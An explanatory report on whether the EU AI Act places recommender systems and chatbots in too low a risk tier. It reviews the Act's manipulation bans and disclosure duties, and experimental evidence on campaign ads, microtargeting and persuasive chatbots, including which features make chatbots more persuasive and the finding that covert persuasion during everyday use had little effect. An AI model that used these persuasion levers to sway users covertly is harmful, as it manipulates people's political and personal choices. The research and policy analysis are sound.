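# Are persuasion and recommendation systems wrongly placed in low risk tiers?

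## Where risk tiers place persuasion and recommendation systems

Rules for artificial intelligence often sort AI systems into risk tiers. A risk tier is a class of systems that carry the same legal or company duties because someone has judged them equally risky. At the top of such a scheme a system may face a ban, or long testing and paperwork before launch. At the bottom its maker may owe users a one-line notice, or nothing at all. The best-known scheme is the European Union's AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026. (Some AI companies run tiered schemes of their own for their most capable models.)

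Risk tiers tend to place recommender systems and chatbots near the bottom. Recommender systems choose and order what a user sees, such as the next video, the posts in a feed or the products on a shop's front page. Their owners often tune them to raise clicks, time spent or return visits, which is known as engagement optimisation. Chatbots converse with people, and some people use a companion chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. Critics of this placement argue that both change what people believe, buy and do by more than a low tier implies. Whether the critics are right depends on measurements, but the wording of the law determines what those measurements would have to show.

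Persuasion is an attempt to change what someone believes, wants or does through communication. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, bypassing their judgement or exploiting a weakness. A chatbot persuades a voter if it gives accurate arguments for a new tax, but manipulates the voter if it makes up the figures. The boundary is blurry in practice, since plenty of ordinary advertising plays on some weakness, yet European law relies heavily on it. The AI Act bans some manipulation and has very few provisions on persuasion as such.

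### How the AI Act defines and sorts risk

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives this definition and the principle that follows from it, that higher risks face stricter rules. The definition does not include a formula for combining probability and severity. A regulator therefore cannot use it to decide whether a one-in-a-million chance of a death is a larger risk than a near-certain loss of ten euros, or how to count a tiny effect on a hundred million people.

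The European Commission, the EU's executive, usually draws the result as a pyramid with four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Gil Gasiola, in *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025), pointed out that "high-risk" is the only level the Act expressly defines, and argued that the transparency duties behind the "limited risk" label apply alongside the levels and do not form one. The Commission still counts them as a level. Its web page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) lists systems "posing transparency risks" as one of four categories. A system can be high-risk and also subject to a duty to disclose information to users, so a disclosure duty is not evidence that anyone found the risk to be limited.

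### The bans on manipulation

Article 5 contains the bans, and two of them concern influence over people. The first covers manipulative techniques. In the adopted text, as the Council of the European Union published it, a practice falls under this ban only if it meets every one of these conditions:

1. The AI system uses subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
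2. The aim or the effect is to distort the behaviour of a person or group materially.
3. The distortion comes about because the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision.
4. They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm to them or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

Much of the rule's narrowness comes from the last condition, that the harm be significant. Lawmakers explained in recital 29 (one of the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law) that significant harms include, in particular, sufficiently important damage to physical health, psychological health or financial interests. Such harm may build up over time, and the company need not have intended it. They added that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they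 comply with the law.

The conditions fit a fraudulent chatbot much better than a feed. A video feed might learn, from watch time alone, to show a user whatever keeps them up until three in the morning. The effect on behaviour may be real, and an effect alone satisfies the second condition. But the first condition requires a technique that is "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, and no one designed a deceptive technique here. It is unclear whether a regulator could interpret the two conditions broadly enough to cover a system that learned its own methods.

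The second ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability. It doesn't require a particular technique or an impaired decision, but it still requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. It applies only to vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. A child who uses a companion chatbot plainly qualifies as vulnerable, but a lonely, middle-aged adult with a decent income probably does not, unless a regulator treats isolation as a "social situation".

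While the Act was still a draft, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, criticised the ban for covering only subliminal techniques, which research had not shown could change behaviour. Lawmakers then widened the ban, but they did not adopt the essay's suggestions to treat measurable psychological differences as vulnerabilities when a system exploits them and to add harm to people's time and autonomy to the list of harms. The second omission matters for engagement-driven feeds, since lost time is the most direct harm they could cause. A regulator could argue from the words "in particular" in recital 29 that lost time counts as significant harm, but might not succeed.

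A year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found no announced enforcement of any of them. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* stresses that each case needs its own assessment and that the Commission's guidelines on the bans are not binding. A persuasion experiment can show that people changed their answers, perhaps even their decisions. This would help a regulator assess the fourth condition but provide little evidence on the fifth.

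### The high-risk list and its election entry

The tier below the bans covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they meet strict duties. They must run a risk-management process, check their training data, write technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment, which they mostly do themselves. A system is high-risk if it is part of a regulated product that needs third-party approval, such as a medical device, or if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice together with democratic processes.

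Media, retail and companionship are not among the eight high-risk areas. Only one entry, point 8(b), covers persuasion, and it applies to AI systems intended to influence how people vote or the outcome of an election or referendum. Lawmakers added it late in the negotiations, according to Internet Policy Review's *Caught between grand ambitions and small print*. Their reason, stated on the European Commission's *Recital 62* page, was the risk of undue outside interference with the right to vote and of damage to democracy and the rule of law.

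The entry exempts tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that schedules a campaign's canvassers, but it covers a bot that argues with voters on a party's behalf. It is less clear whether it covers software that picks which human-written advert each voter receives, because it could be argued either way whether the advert is the software's output. If it is, the campaign's supplier would find it hard to avoid the high-risk tier. The Act lets providers of listed systems show that theirs poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people. Microtargeting, which means choosing a message for each person from data about that person, would normally involve profiling.

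Whether a system falls under this entry depends on its intended use. A general chatbot that answers a question about party programmes was not built to sway elections, so the entry does not cover it, even if its answers shift votes.

*EU's AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reports that Green members of the European Parliament proposed listing the recommender systems of very large online platforms as high-risk during the negotiations, but the amendment failed. Bertuzzi also explains how these systems might still be covered. The employment area of Annex III includes "access to self-employment", a vague phrase that could reach platforms where people publish their own content. On the most natural reading, this would protect people who earn a living from their posts, since ranking determines who finds an audience. It would not mean that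 anyone had judged the feed's influence on viewers to be high-risk. The same area explicitly lists one narrow kind of targeting, the placing of targeted job advertisements.

### Disclosure duties, and everything else

Article 50 sets out the transparency duties:

- Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious.
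- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that machines can detect.
- Organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must tell the people exposed to it.
- Organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest that no editor has reviewed, must label them.

Chatbots fall under the first duty, but ordinary recommender systems fall under none of the four. The European Commission (2026) explained in its guidelines on Article 50 that interaction requires a two-way, conversational or responsive exchange, and it listed recommender systems, along with spam filters, as examples outside the first duty. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*, noted that the guidelines also exclude recommender systems from the marking duty because these systems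 only rearrange existing content. A recommender that wrote its own posts or read its users' emotions from their faces could fall under one or more of the duties.

In its guide, the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, groups chatbots with recommendation algorithms under "limited risk" as systems with transparency obligations, and adds that "most of these AI systems pose only a low risk". The grouping is correct for chatbots, but for recommendation algorithms it does not match Article 50 as the Commission reads it. It also seems inconsistent with the guide's own introduction, which puts personalised product suggestions among the applications with no or minimal rules. Nor does Article 50 contain any statement that most of these systems pose a low risk. Lawmakers wrote in recital 132 that systems that talk to people or generate content may pose specific risks of impersonation or deception,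 whether or not they also count as high-risk. The transparency duty addresses only this danger, and Article 50 does not assess how persuasive a chatbot is or how attached its users become.

The Commission seems to regard some chatbots in this group as riskier than others. Under its guidelines, a single prominent notice before the first interaction is enough in most cases. But periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where users may form emotional attachments or dependencies, as with AI companions, and where users may be in distress or at risk of "addiction-like behaviours". Reminding users that a companion is a machine does not limit what it may say to keep them talking.

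For all other systems, the Act imposes only one mandatory duty, a general one on all providers to support AI literacy among their staff. Four common products are classified as follows, assuming none meets the conditions for an Article 5 ban.

| Product | High-risk? | Must it disclose that it is AI? | Main duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video feed | No, unless its purpose is to influence votes | No | None specific to it |
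| Shopping recommender | No | No | None specific to it |
| General chatbot | No, unless its purpose is to influence votes | Yes | Disclosure and marking of generated content |
| Companion chatbot | No, on its ordinary use | Yes, probably with repeated reminders | Disclosure and marking of generated content |

The Act separately regulates the general-purpose AI models that products like the general chatbot are built on. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. This duty depends on the model's capabilities and reach, and it does not change the chatbot's own tier.

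### Two explanations for the low placement

In recital 28, lawmakers warned that AI can provide "novel and powerful tools for manipulative, exploitative and social control practices". This is evidence against the explanation that they set light rules for feeds and chatbots because they thought the effects were small. That explanation has some support in recital 26, where they promised rules that match the intensity and scope of the risks. A reader could infer that light rules mean light risks, and the German regulator evidently reads the scheme that way. The recitals contain no estimate of how much a feed or a chatbot influences its users.

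The other explanation is that they left the matter to platform law and consumer law, and the documents are more explicit about this one. Recital 118 places AI built into very large online platforms and search engines under the risk-management rules of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It presumes the corresponding AI Act duties fulfilled unless significant systemic risks emerge that the platform law does not cover. According to the recital, these platforms must already assess how the design of their algorithms contributes to risk. Recital 29 describes the manipulation bans as complementary to the EU directive on unfair commercial practices, which applies whether or not a trader uses AI. A proposed Digital Fairness Act would add to consumer law. The failed Green amendment fits this explanation, because it concerned exactly the recommender systems that the platform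 law already covered. But it would fit the first explanation too, since the rejection alone does not show the reasons for it.

On balance, the documents favour the second explanation, at least for large feeds. It explains the treatment of chatbots less well. A companion app outside any designated platform gets no risk assessment under recital 118, which leaves consumer law, data protection law and the Article 5 bans. Timing may explain part of this gap, since the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The low tier is weak evidence about the size of the effects, because nobody seems to have measured them before choosing it.

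### What applies now

In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable because, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards for high-risk systems were late, national authorities were slow to set up their assessment bodies, and the burden on companies was heavier than expected. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that the amending law entered into force on 27 July.

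The two bans on manipulation and exploitation have applied since 2 February 2025, and the amendment did not postpone them. The chatbot disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, only the duty to mark generated content came with a grace period, which gave systems already on the market by that date until 2 December 2026 to comply. Breaches of Article 50 can cost a company up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

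The AI Act's high-risk duties have been postponed. For the uses in Annex III, they now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. As of early December 2026, the Act therefore requires the same notice for a chatbot built to swing an election as for a shop's customer service bot. Separate EU rules on political advertising may also apply to the election chatbot, as may the ban on manipulation if its conditions are met.

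The amendment also shows that lawmakers can add bans when they want to. They cited technological and social developments since 2024 and banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, but they added no ban on persuasion or recommendation systems. The two new bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

### The units of the evidence

Any argument about whether the low tier is right must therefore rest on evidence that lawmakers did not supply. Most of that evidence comes from randomised experiments, in which researchers assign people by chance to a treatment (a message, a chatbot conversation, a changed feed) or to a comparison group that does not receive it. The effect size is how much the treatment changes an outcome. Studies report it in several units, and confusing the units can make the same result look trivial or alarming.

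Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people to discuss a new tax with a chatbot, and another 1,000 to discuss gardening with it. Afterwards, 540 people (54%) in the tax group support the tax, compared with 500 (50%) in the gardening group. The effect is 4 percentage points. Calling it "4 per cent" would be wrong, since 540 is 8% more than 500.

The researchers also ask everybody to rate the tax from 0 to 100. The averages come out at 50 and 55. To compare this with studies that used other scales, they divide by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out people's answers are. If the SD is 25, the effect is

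$$\frac{55 - 50}{25} = 0.2 \text{ SD}.$$

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 SD moves a person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 58th percentile. In some studies, "percentage point" also means a one-point move on a 0-to-100 rating scale. This can mislead readers, because an average rise of five points could mean that everyone viewed the tax slightly more favorably and no one changed sides.

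Now suppose that only half of the people invited to the tax conversation ever opened it. The 4-point difference is still a correct answer to one question: what happens, on average, when you assign people to this treatment, including those it never reaches? That average is the intention-to-treat effect. If the invitation by itself changed nobody's mind, the effect on the people who did open the conversation must have been twice as large:

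$$\frac{4 \text{ percentage points}}{0.5} = 8 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The larger figure is the effect of a conversation on someone who has one. The smaller figure is closer to the effect a campaign would get from its spending if the public ignored the chatbot as often as the invited group did.

A large part of the difference between the two main kinds of study is also how often people ignore the treatment. In a survey experiment, researchers pay recruits to see a message or hold a conversation, then measure their answers, often within minutes. Nearly everyone receives the treatment and gives it some attention, so the method is good at showing whether a message can change minds at all. But it probably overstates the effect the same message would have on someone scrolling past it, and it measures questionnaire answers rather than purchases or votes.

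In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign people to versions of a product, which they then use more or less as they normally would. People pay patchy attention and see rival messages, and researchers can often follow their behaviour over weeks or months. Results are usually reported as intention-to-treat effects and tend to be smaller. A field experiment that finds a small effect can still miss effects that work through the whole network, because when researchers change the feed of a few thousand volunteers, the volunteers' friends, the journalists they read and the politicians they follow all keep the old one.

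## Experiments on political advertising and targeted messages

The best evidence that persuasion barely affects individuals comes from American election campaigns, but researchers have mostly studied the elections in which voters are hardest to persuade. The evidence is therefore weaker support than it seems for placing other kinds of persuasion in low risk tiers. Influence on voting is the only kind on the AI Act's high-risk list, so if its effects were negligible, putting the others in lower tiers would look easier to defend.

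### Campaign contact

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analysed 49 field experiments, 40 by other researchers and nine of their own. The campaigns used mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising. For contact in the last two months before a general election, the average estimated effect on vote choice in the earlier studies was 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from −0.29 to 0.55. At the central estimate, a campaign wins over about one voter in every 800 it reaches, which could still decide a very close race.

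Few of the earlier studies measured face-to-face persuasion precisely, so Kalla and Broockman ran their own experiments with Working America, a canvassing organisation. They first enrolled voters in an online survey on many topics, so that voters would not connect it with the later visit. Canvassers then knocked on their doors and delivered either a political pitch or an unrelated placebo message. The follow-up survey went only to people who had come to the door, so voters whom the canvassers never reached did not dilute the measured effect. Four of these experiments measured opinion in the last two months of the 2016 campaign, and their pooled effect was −0.005 standard deviations, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 0.020.

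The same canvassers did persuade people earlier in the year. In late August they raised support for the Democratic candidate in Ohio's Senate race by 5.9 points, but the gain had vanished when the researchers surveyed the same voters again near election day. Visits closer to the election had no effect even at first. Television advertising for Rick Perry, then running for governor, produced a gain of 5.4 points that disappeared within a week.

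Campaigns also have larger effects when the ballot shows no party labels. In referendums on ballot measures the average effect was 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. The average for primary elections was higher, at 4.5 points, but too imprecise to rule out zero. Kalla and Broockman suggest that by the end of a general election, voters have a party to follow and have heard most of the arguments from the news, so a campaign can tell them little that would change their minds. If they are right, the general election results reflect the conditions of those elections more than how persuadable people are, and don't transfer easily to a new tax, an unfamiliar product or a medical decision. The evidence for concern under the AI Act's election entry is therefore stronger for referendums than for general elections.

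Some campaigns found persuadable voters even late in a general election by first running an experiment. In North Carolina, Working America's flyers attacked the Republican governor over a law on transgender people's bathroom use. Black voters seemed to respond well but white voters seemed to respond badly, contrary to the organisation's expectations, so it removed many white voters from its lists. In a policy brief, *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (2017), Kalla and Broockman credited this method with 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than targeting by polls and intuition. They were more cautious in the full paper, because the late estimates did not come from random assignment and could be statistical flukes.

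### Political advertisements

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran a survey experiment in each of 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. They showed people current campaign adverts or, as a placebo, a car insurance advert. The study made 59 experimental comparisons, using 49 adverts and 34,000 people. The average advert moved opinion of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on voting intentions could be due to chance. Over nine in ten people shown a campaign advert recalled seeing one. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argued that research which isolates one element from the other influences in a real campaign probably overstates what campaigns achieve.

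A small average can hide large effects that cancel out, for example if an advert wins over independents and annoys partisans. Coppock and colleagues checked whether effects differed by party, state, date and type of advert, and found little variation. The largest positive result in any week was 0.43 of a scale point, according to the paper's *Errata*. Some of that was probably noise, because each week's sample was one or two thousand people.

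They did estimate that the true effect on vote choice varies between experiments with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. This is small in absolute terms but nearly three times the average effect, so a campaign might gain more by finding its best advert than by buying more of the average one. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, by Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, analysed a much larger dataset, the complete archive of a commercial testing platform, with 617 adverts from 51 campaigns and over 500,000 respondents. It found small but meaningful differences between adverts. Campaigns that test many adverts and run the best one should therefore beat the averages above, and software that writes variants cheaply makes such testing easier.

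All of these experiments added one advert to a campaign already full of them, whereas *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of removing political adverts. Working with Meta, which owns both platforms, the researchers recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users and removed all political adverts from the feeds of a random subset for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Facebook users who kept the adverts saw 23 a week on average. Removing them had no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarisation or opinion of the candidates. For another group on Facebook, the researchers removed only the adverts that campaigns had targeted using their own data, such as uploaded lists of supporters. Trump's vote rose slightly in that group, but the researchers attributed this to chance because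 removing all political adverts had no such effect.

The campaigns were mostly not trying to change minds, though. Of the presidential adverts that people saw on Facebook, 46% asked for donations and 26% tried to persuade, and each party showed its adverts mainly to its own supporters. The finding of "no detectable effect" on votes also doesn't rule out effects that a campaign would happily pay for. The best estimate was that seeing all the adverts gained a party 2 net votes per 100 of its own supporters, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. (Someone who switches from one candidate to the other counts as two net votes.)

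### Matching the message to the person

The averages may be small because everyone gets the same message. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested this in three Facebook advertising campaigns for consumer products, reported in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. They inferred each person's personality from a single "Like", classing fans of the science-fiction title *Stargate* as introverts and people who liked a page called "Making People Laugh" as extraverts.

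In the first campaign, adverts for a beauty retailer reached 3.1 million women. Matching the advert to a woman's personality made no difference to clicks, but women who saw a matched advert were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those who saw a mismatched one. The absolute difference was small. The matched groups made 238 purchases among 1.58 million women and the mismatched groups made 152 among 1.55 million, or about one extra purchase for every 19,000 women reached.

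It is also unclear whether the matching caused the extra purchases. Within the audience an advertiser selects, Facebook's software shows each advert to the people it predicts will respond, not to a random sample. *The A-B Test Deception*, a paper on advertising experiments, explains that each advert therefore reaches a different mix of users, so a comparison between two adverts is also a comparison between two groups of people. If the software happened to send the "introverted" beauty advert to the keenest shoppers among the *Stargate* fans, that advert would sell more than the "extraverted" one even if personality had no effect. Researchers still face this problem. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* (2026) reports signs that Meta's system did not distribute that study's adverts at random.

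Matz and colleagues' figures for their second campaign, which promoted a crossword app, fit this objection. Among users they classed as low in openness to new experience, the matched advert reached 18,210 people and the mismatched one 8,926. Matching seemed to work very well in this group, with 0.96% installing the app after the matched advert and 0.41% after the mismatched one. Among users classed as high in openness, the two adverts reached similar numbers, and matching brought no benefit. This pattern is suggestive at most, because unequal numbers don't prove that the adverts reached different kinds of people, and in the beauty campaign the matched adverts did better although the numbers were nearly equal. Still, in all three campaigns it is hard to separate an effect of wording from an effect of delivery.

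### Targeted messages written by AI

In a survey experiment, the researchers decide who sees each message, which removes the delivery problem. Language models then made it cheap to write a version for every type of reader. Studies from before 2025 used models that are now old, and mostly asked people what they thought of the messages. In one test in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), participants rated AI-written iPhone adverts. After seeing an advert written for extraverts, participants would pay $33 more for the phone for each standard deviation higher they scored on extraversion. The equivalent figure for openness was $19, which could be due to chance.

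Simchon and colleagues (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, ran four studies of political adverts with British samples of 440 to 804 people. Each participant rated ten adverts for persuasiveness, and adverts that matched their personality scored higher. A 2025 follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, confirmed the advantage and found that it persisted when people were warned, which matters for rules that rely on disclosure. However, rating an advert as persuasive is weak evidence that it changed the person's mind. Simchon and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions, so the ratings account for about a sixth of the variation in those outcomes.

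In studies that measured attitudes directly, tailoring usually added little. In 2024 Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages tailored to readers' personal data, and on average these changed opinions no more than its untailored messages. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes two later survey experiments in which the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues compared tailored messages and interactive chats with a single generic argument. All of these changed attitudes, but neither tailoring nor interaction clearly improved on the generic argument.

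There is at least one exception. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, describe an experiment that Tappin and others published in 2023. On universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, both a randomly chosen message and a message optimised for the whole audience changed opinion. On an immigration policy, only microtargeted messages had a clear effect. The gain from microtargeting therefore seems to depend on the issue, and nobody can yet predict it well.

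### Why the targeting studies seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement is about outcomes. A purchase of make-up, a rating of an advert and an opinion on immigration are different things, and a message can easily change one without the others. The rest comes largely from what researchers compare the targeted message with. Suppose a campaign has two adverts and two equally large groups of voters, and these invented figures give the rise in support in percentage points:

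| | Younger voters | Older voters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees the economy advert | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyone sees the health advert | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Each group sees the advert that suits it | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Each group sees the wrong advert | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

Targeting has an effect of 3.5 points, more than twice the 1.5 points from the wrong adverts and 40% more than the 2.5-point average from adverts picked at random. But showing everyone the economy advert would have an effect of 3 points, and targeting adds only half a point to that.

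In their first two campaigns, Matz and colleagues compared matched adverts with mismatched ones, the comparison most likely to show a large effect. In the third, for a puzzle game, they compared an advert tailored to introverts with the company's standard one. Of the people reached, 0.37% installed the game after the tailored advert and 0.32% after the standard one, the smallest relative gain of the three campaigns.

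For a regulator, the comparison with the best single message is the most useful, because a campaign without personal data would send that message. On the evidence so far, a system used to influence elections could be nearly as persuasive without profiling people as with it, provided it has a good message. There may still be good privacy reasons for the AI Act's stricter treatment of listed systems that profile people.

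### Conversation and repetition

Unlike an advert, a chatbot can answer the objection a particular person has just raised. Canvassing is the closest comparison in the campaign research. Working America's canvassers asked each voter which issue mattered most to them and argued from there, but still had no measurable effect in the last weeks of most races. That should lower expectations for chatbots in general elections. It is much weaker evidence about other subjects, or about a conversation partner that has no script, doesn't have to move on to other voters, and can reply in detail to almost anything.

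An even larger gap in the evidence is the effect of repetition. Coppock and colleagues measured the effect of one more advert in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands, and Kalla and Broockman mostly measured the effect of a single contact. Neither result shows how much the hundredth message adds compared with the first. Allcott and colleagues came closer to measuring repeated exposure. The median Facebook user in their comparison group saw about nine political adverts a week, or roughly 55 over the six weeks, but most of the presidential adverts came from the user's own side.

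Velez and colleagues point out that one-off experiments with an unfamiliar chatbot could understate chatbots' influence, because someone who talks to the same chatbot every day may come to trust it, and it may remember what they have told it. The experiments could also overstate that influence, because few people bring up a given political topic with a chatbot unless a researcher pays them to.

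## Survey experiments with chatbots told to persuade

Survey experiments provide the main evidence for placing persuasive chatbots in a higher risk tier. Researchers instruct a chatbot to argue for a position in conversation with a participant, then measure how much the participant's opinion changes. Opinions change more than they do after a political advert in the same kind of study. Researchers mostly agree that the immediate effect is real, but disagree about what causes it and whether chatbots persuade better than people do.

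### The standard design

Most of these experiments follow the same steps:

1. Researchers recruit people online and pay them to take part.
2. Each participant rates a statement about, say, a tax or a border policy, often from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement).
3. Software assigns participants by chance to a treatment group or a control group.
4. People in the treatment group exchange written messages with a chatbot that has instructions to argue for one side. The control group chats about something harmless, watches an unrelated video or does nothing.
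5. Everyone rates the statement again.
6. The researchers subtract the control group's average from the treatment group's.

Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, the treatment group ends at 51, and the control group ends at 42. The effect is 9 points, the treatment group's 11-point rise minus the control group's 2-point rise, because some people change their answers even when nobody argues with them.

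The first rating also lets researchers tell the chatbot to argue against whatever the participant believes. Some studies do this, while others fix the chatbot's side in advance. Arguing only with opponents leaves more room to show an effect, because someone who already rates a policy at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points.

### Origins in research on conspiracy theories

This line of research began as an attempt to make people's beliefs more accurate. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with GPT-4 Turbo. Participants first described a theory they believed, and their evidence for it, in their own words, according to MIT Sloan, where two of the researchers worked. The chatbot could then respond to that specific evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was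 still there two months later.

The result suggests that many believers had never heard a good answer to their particular reasons for believing. Influential theories had held instead that such beliefs resist evidence because they meet psychological needs.

Later trials found effects in the same direction. The AI Trials Observatory, a running review by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg of randomised trials on AI and the accuracy of people's beliefs, published its first release in November 2026. Velez and colleagues report that the release put the average reduction in conspiracy belief at 0.45 standard deviations (SD) across nine trials. If beliefs follow a bell curve, that moves someone from the middle of the control group to about its 33rd percentile.

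Chatbots can also inform people about ordinary politics. In experiments with 2,858 people, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that talking to a chatbot raised belief in true information and lowered belief in misinformation as much as searching the internet did.

### How far one conversation moves political opinion

The largest study by far is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they averaged seven, which took nine minutes.

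On average across conditions, the chatbots moved opinion 9.4 points towards their side on a 0-to-100 rating scale, and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with them at the start. These figures don't show what share of people changed sides.

Reading a short text had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. Some participants only read a 200-word message written by a model, which moved opinion by 6.1 points for GPT-4o and 6.9 for GPT-4.5. Conversations with the same models moved opinion 2.9 and 3.6 points further. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear gain from interaction, but their study was much smaller and could easily have missed a difference of three points.

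A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, or roughly three to four points. This is more than in the campaign experiments, where the effects of early canvassing and television adverts had mostly vanished by the time researchers checked again. It also makes it less likely that participants were just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, which could explain a shift within minutes but is a poor explanation for one that lasts a month.

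In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin and colleagues report similar experiments with 12 models during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The chatbots changed voters' opinions in all three countries, and about a third of the initial shift remained some weeks later, according to PsyPost. These changes count somewhat against the idea that voters late in a campaign have already heard the arguments, since they responded to a whole discussion.

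The researchers had paid participants to talk to the chatbot. It is unclear how many people would otherwise choose to have a long, demanding political argument with one, and Hackenburg and colleagues call this the critical bottleneck for AI persuasion in the real world. Velez and colleagues later found that eight weeks of covert persuasion during everyday use moved opinion only a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation.

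### Chatbots compared with campaign adverts

Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that Lin and colleagues' effects were several times larger than those of typical political adverts. However, the figures for adverts came from earlier experiments with different participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with adverts more directly in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025 they assigned 12,988 Americans to talk with one of four chatbots, watch a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds, or receive a placebo. The chatbots argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college tuition, or against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour.

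They counted a participant as persuaded only if the person ended up on the chatbot's side of the question, so these figures really are percentages of people:

| Treatment | Immigration: effect in percentage points | Minimum wage: effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Human advocate on video | 13.5 | 5.9 |
| Average of the four chatbots | 20.3 | 13.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
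| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |

The immigration result is more trustworthy than the minimum wage result, because a technical fault made the minimum wage video show up as a blank page. The researchers instead took the video's effect from an earlier experiment and reweighted it to match the new participants.

Even on immigration, the chatbots had much more time and used many more words than the video. The typical conversation ran to seven turns and contained 614 words from the chatbot, far more than anyone can say in a one-minute video. The comparison is fair for a campaign choosing between the two formats, but it does not show that AI argues better than the person in the video. An advert also works on people who would never agree to a conversation.

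In November 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 6,157 people and newer models. This time the chatbots always argued against the participant's own view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was again the most persuasive and Grok 4 the least, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in between. All of these models are now at least a year old. On the minimum wage the effects ranged from 10.7 to 16.7 points. The chatbots had larger effects when they argued for the liberal position. It is unclear whether they argued that side better or the conservatives in the sample were easier to persuade.

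Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbots' lead over adverts to recent gains in general capability, because one of their earlier studies found no such lead with an older model. The ranking of models in the second experiment fits this explanation less well, since Grok 4 was the least persuasive despite its impressive scores on academic benchmarks.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied several features of their chatbots, which they call levers, and estimated how much each one added. All of these figures are points on the 0-to-100 scale:

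| Change | Gain | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Selecting replies for persuasiveness, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Selecting replies for persuasiveness, companies' own models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 | 8.5 |

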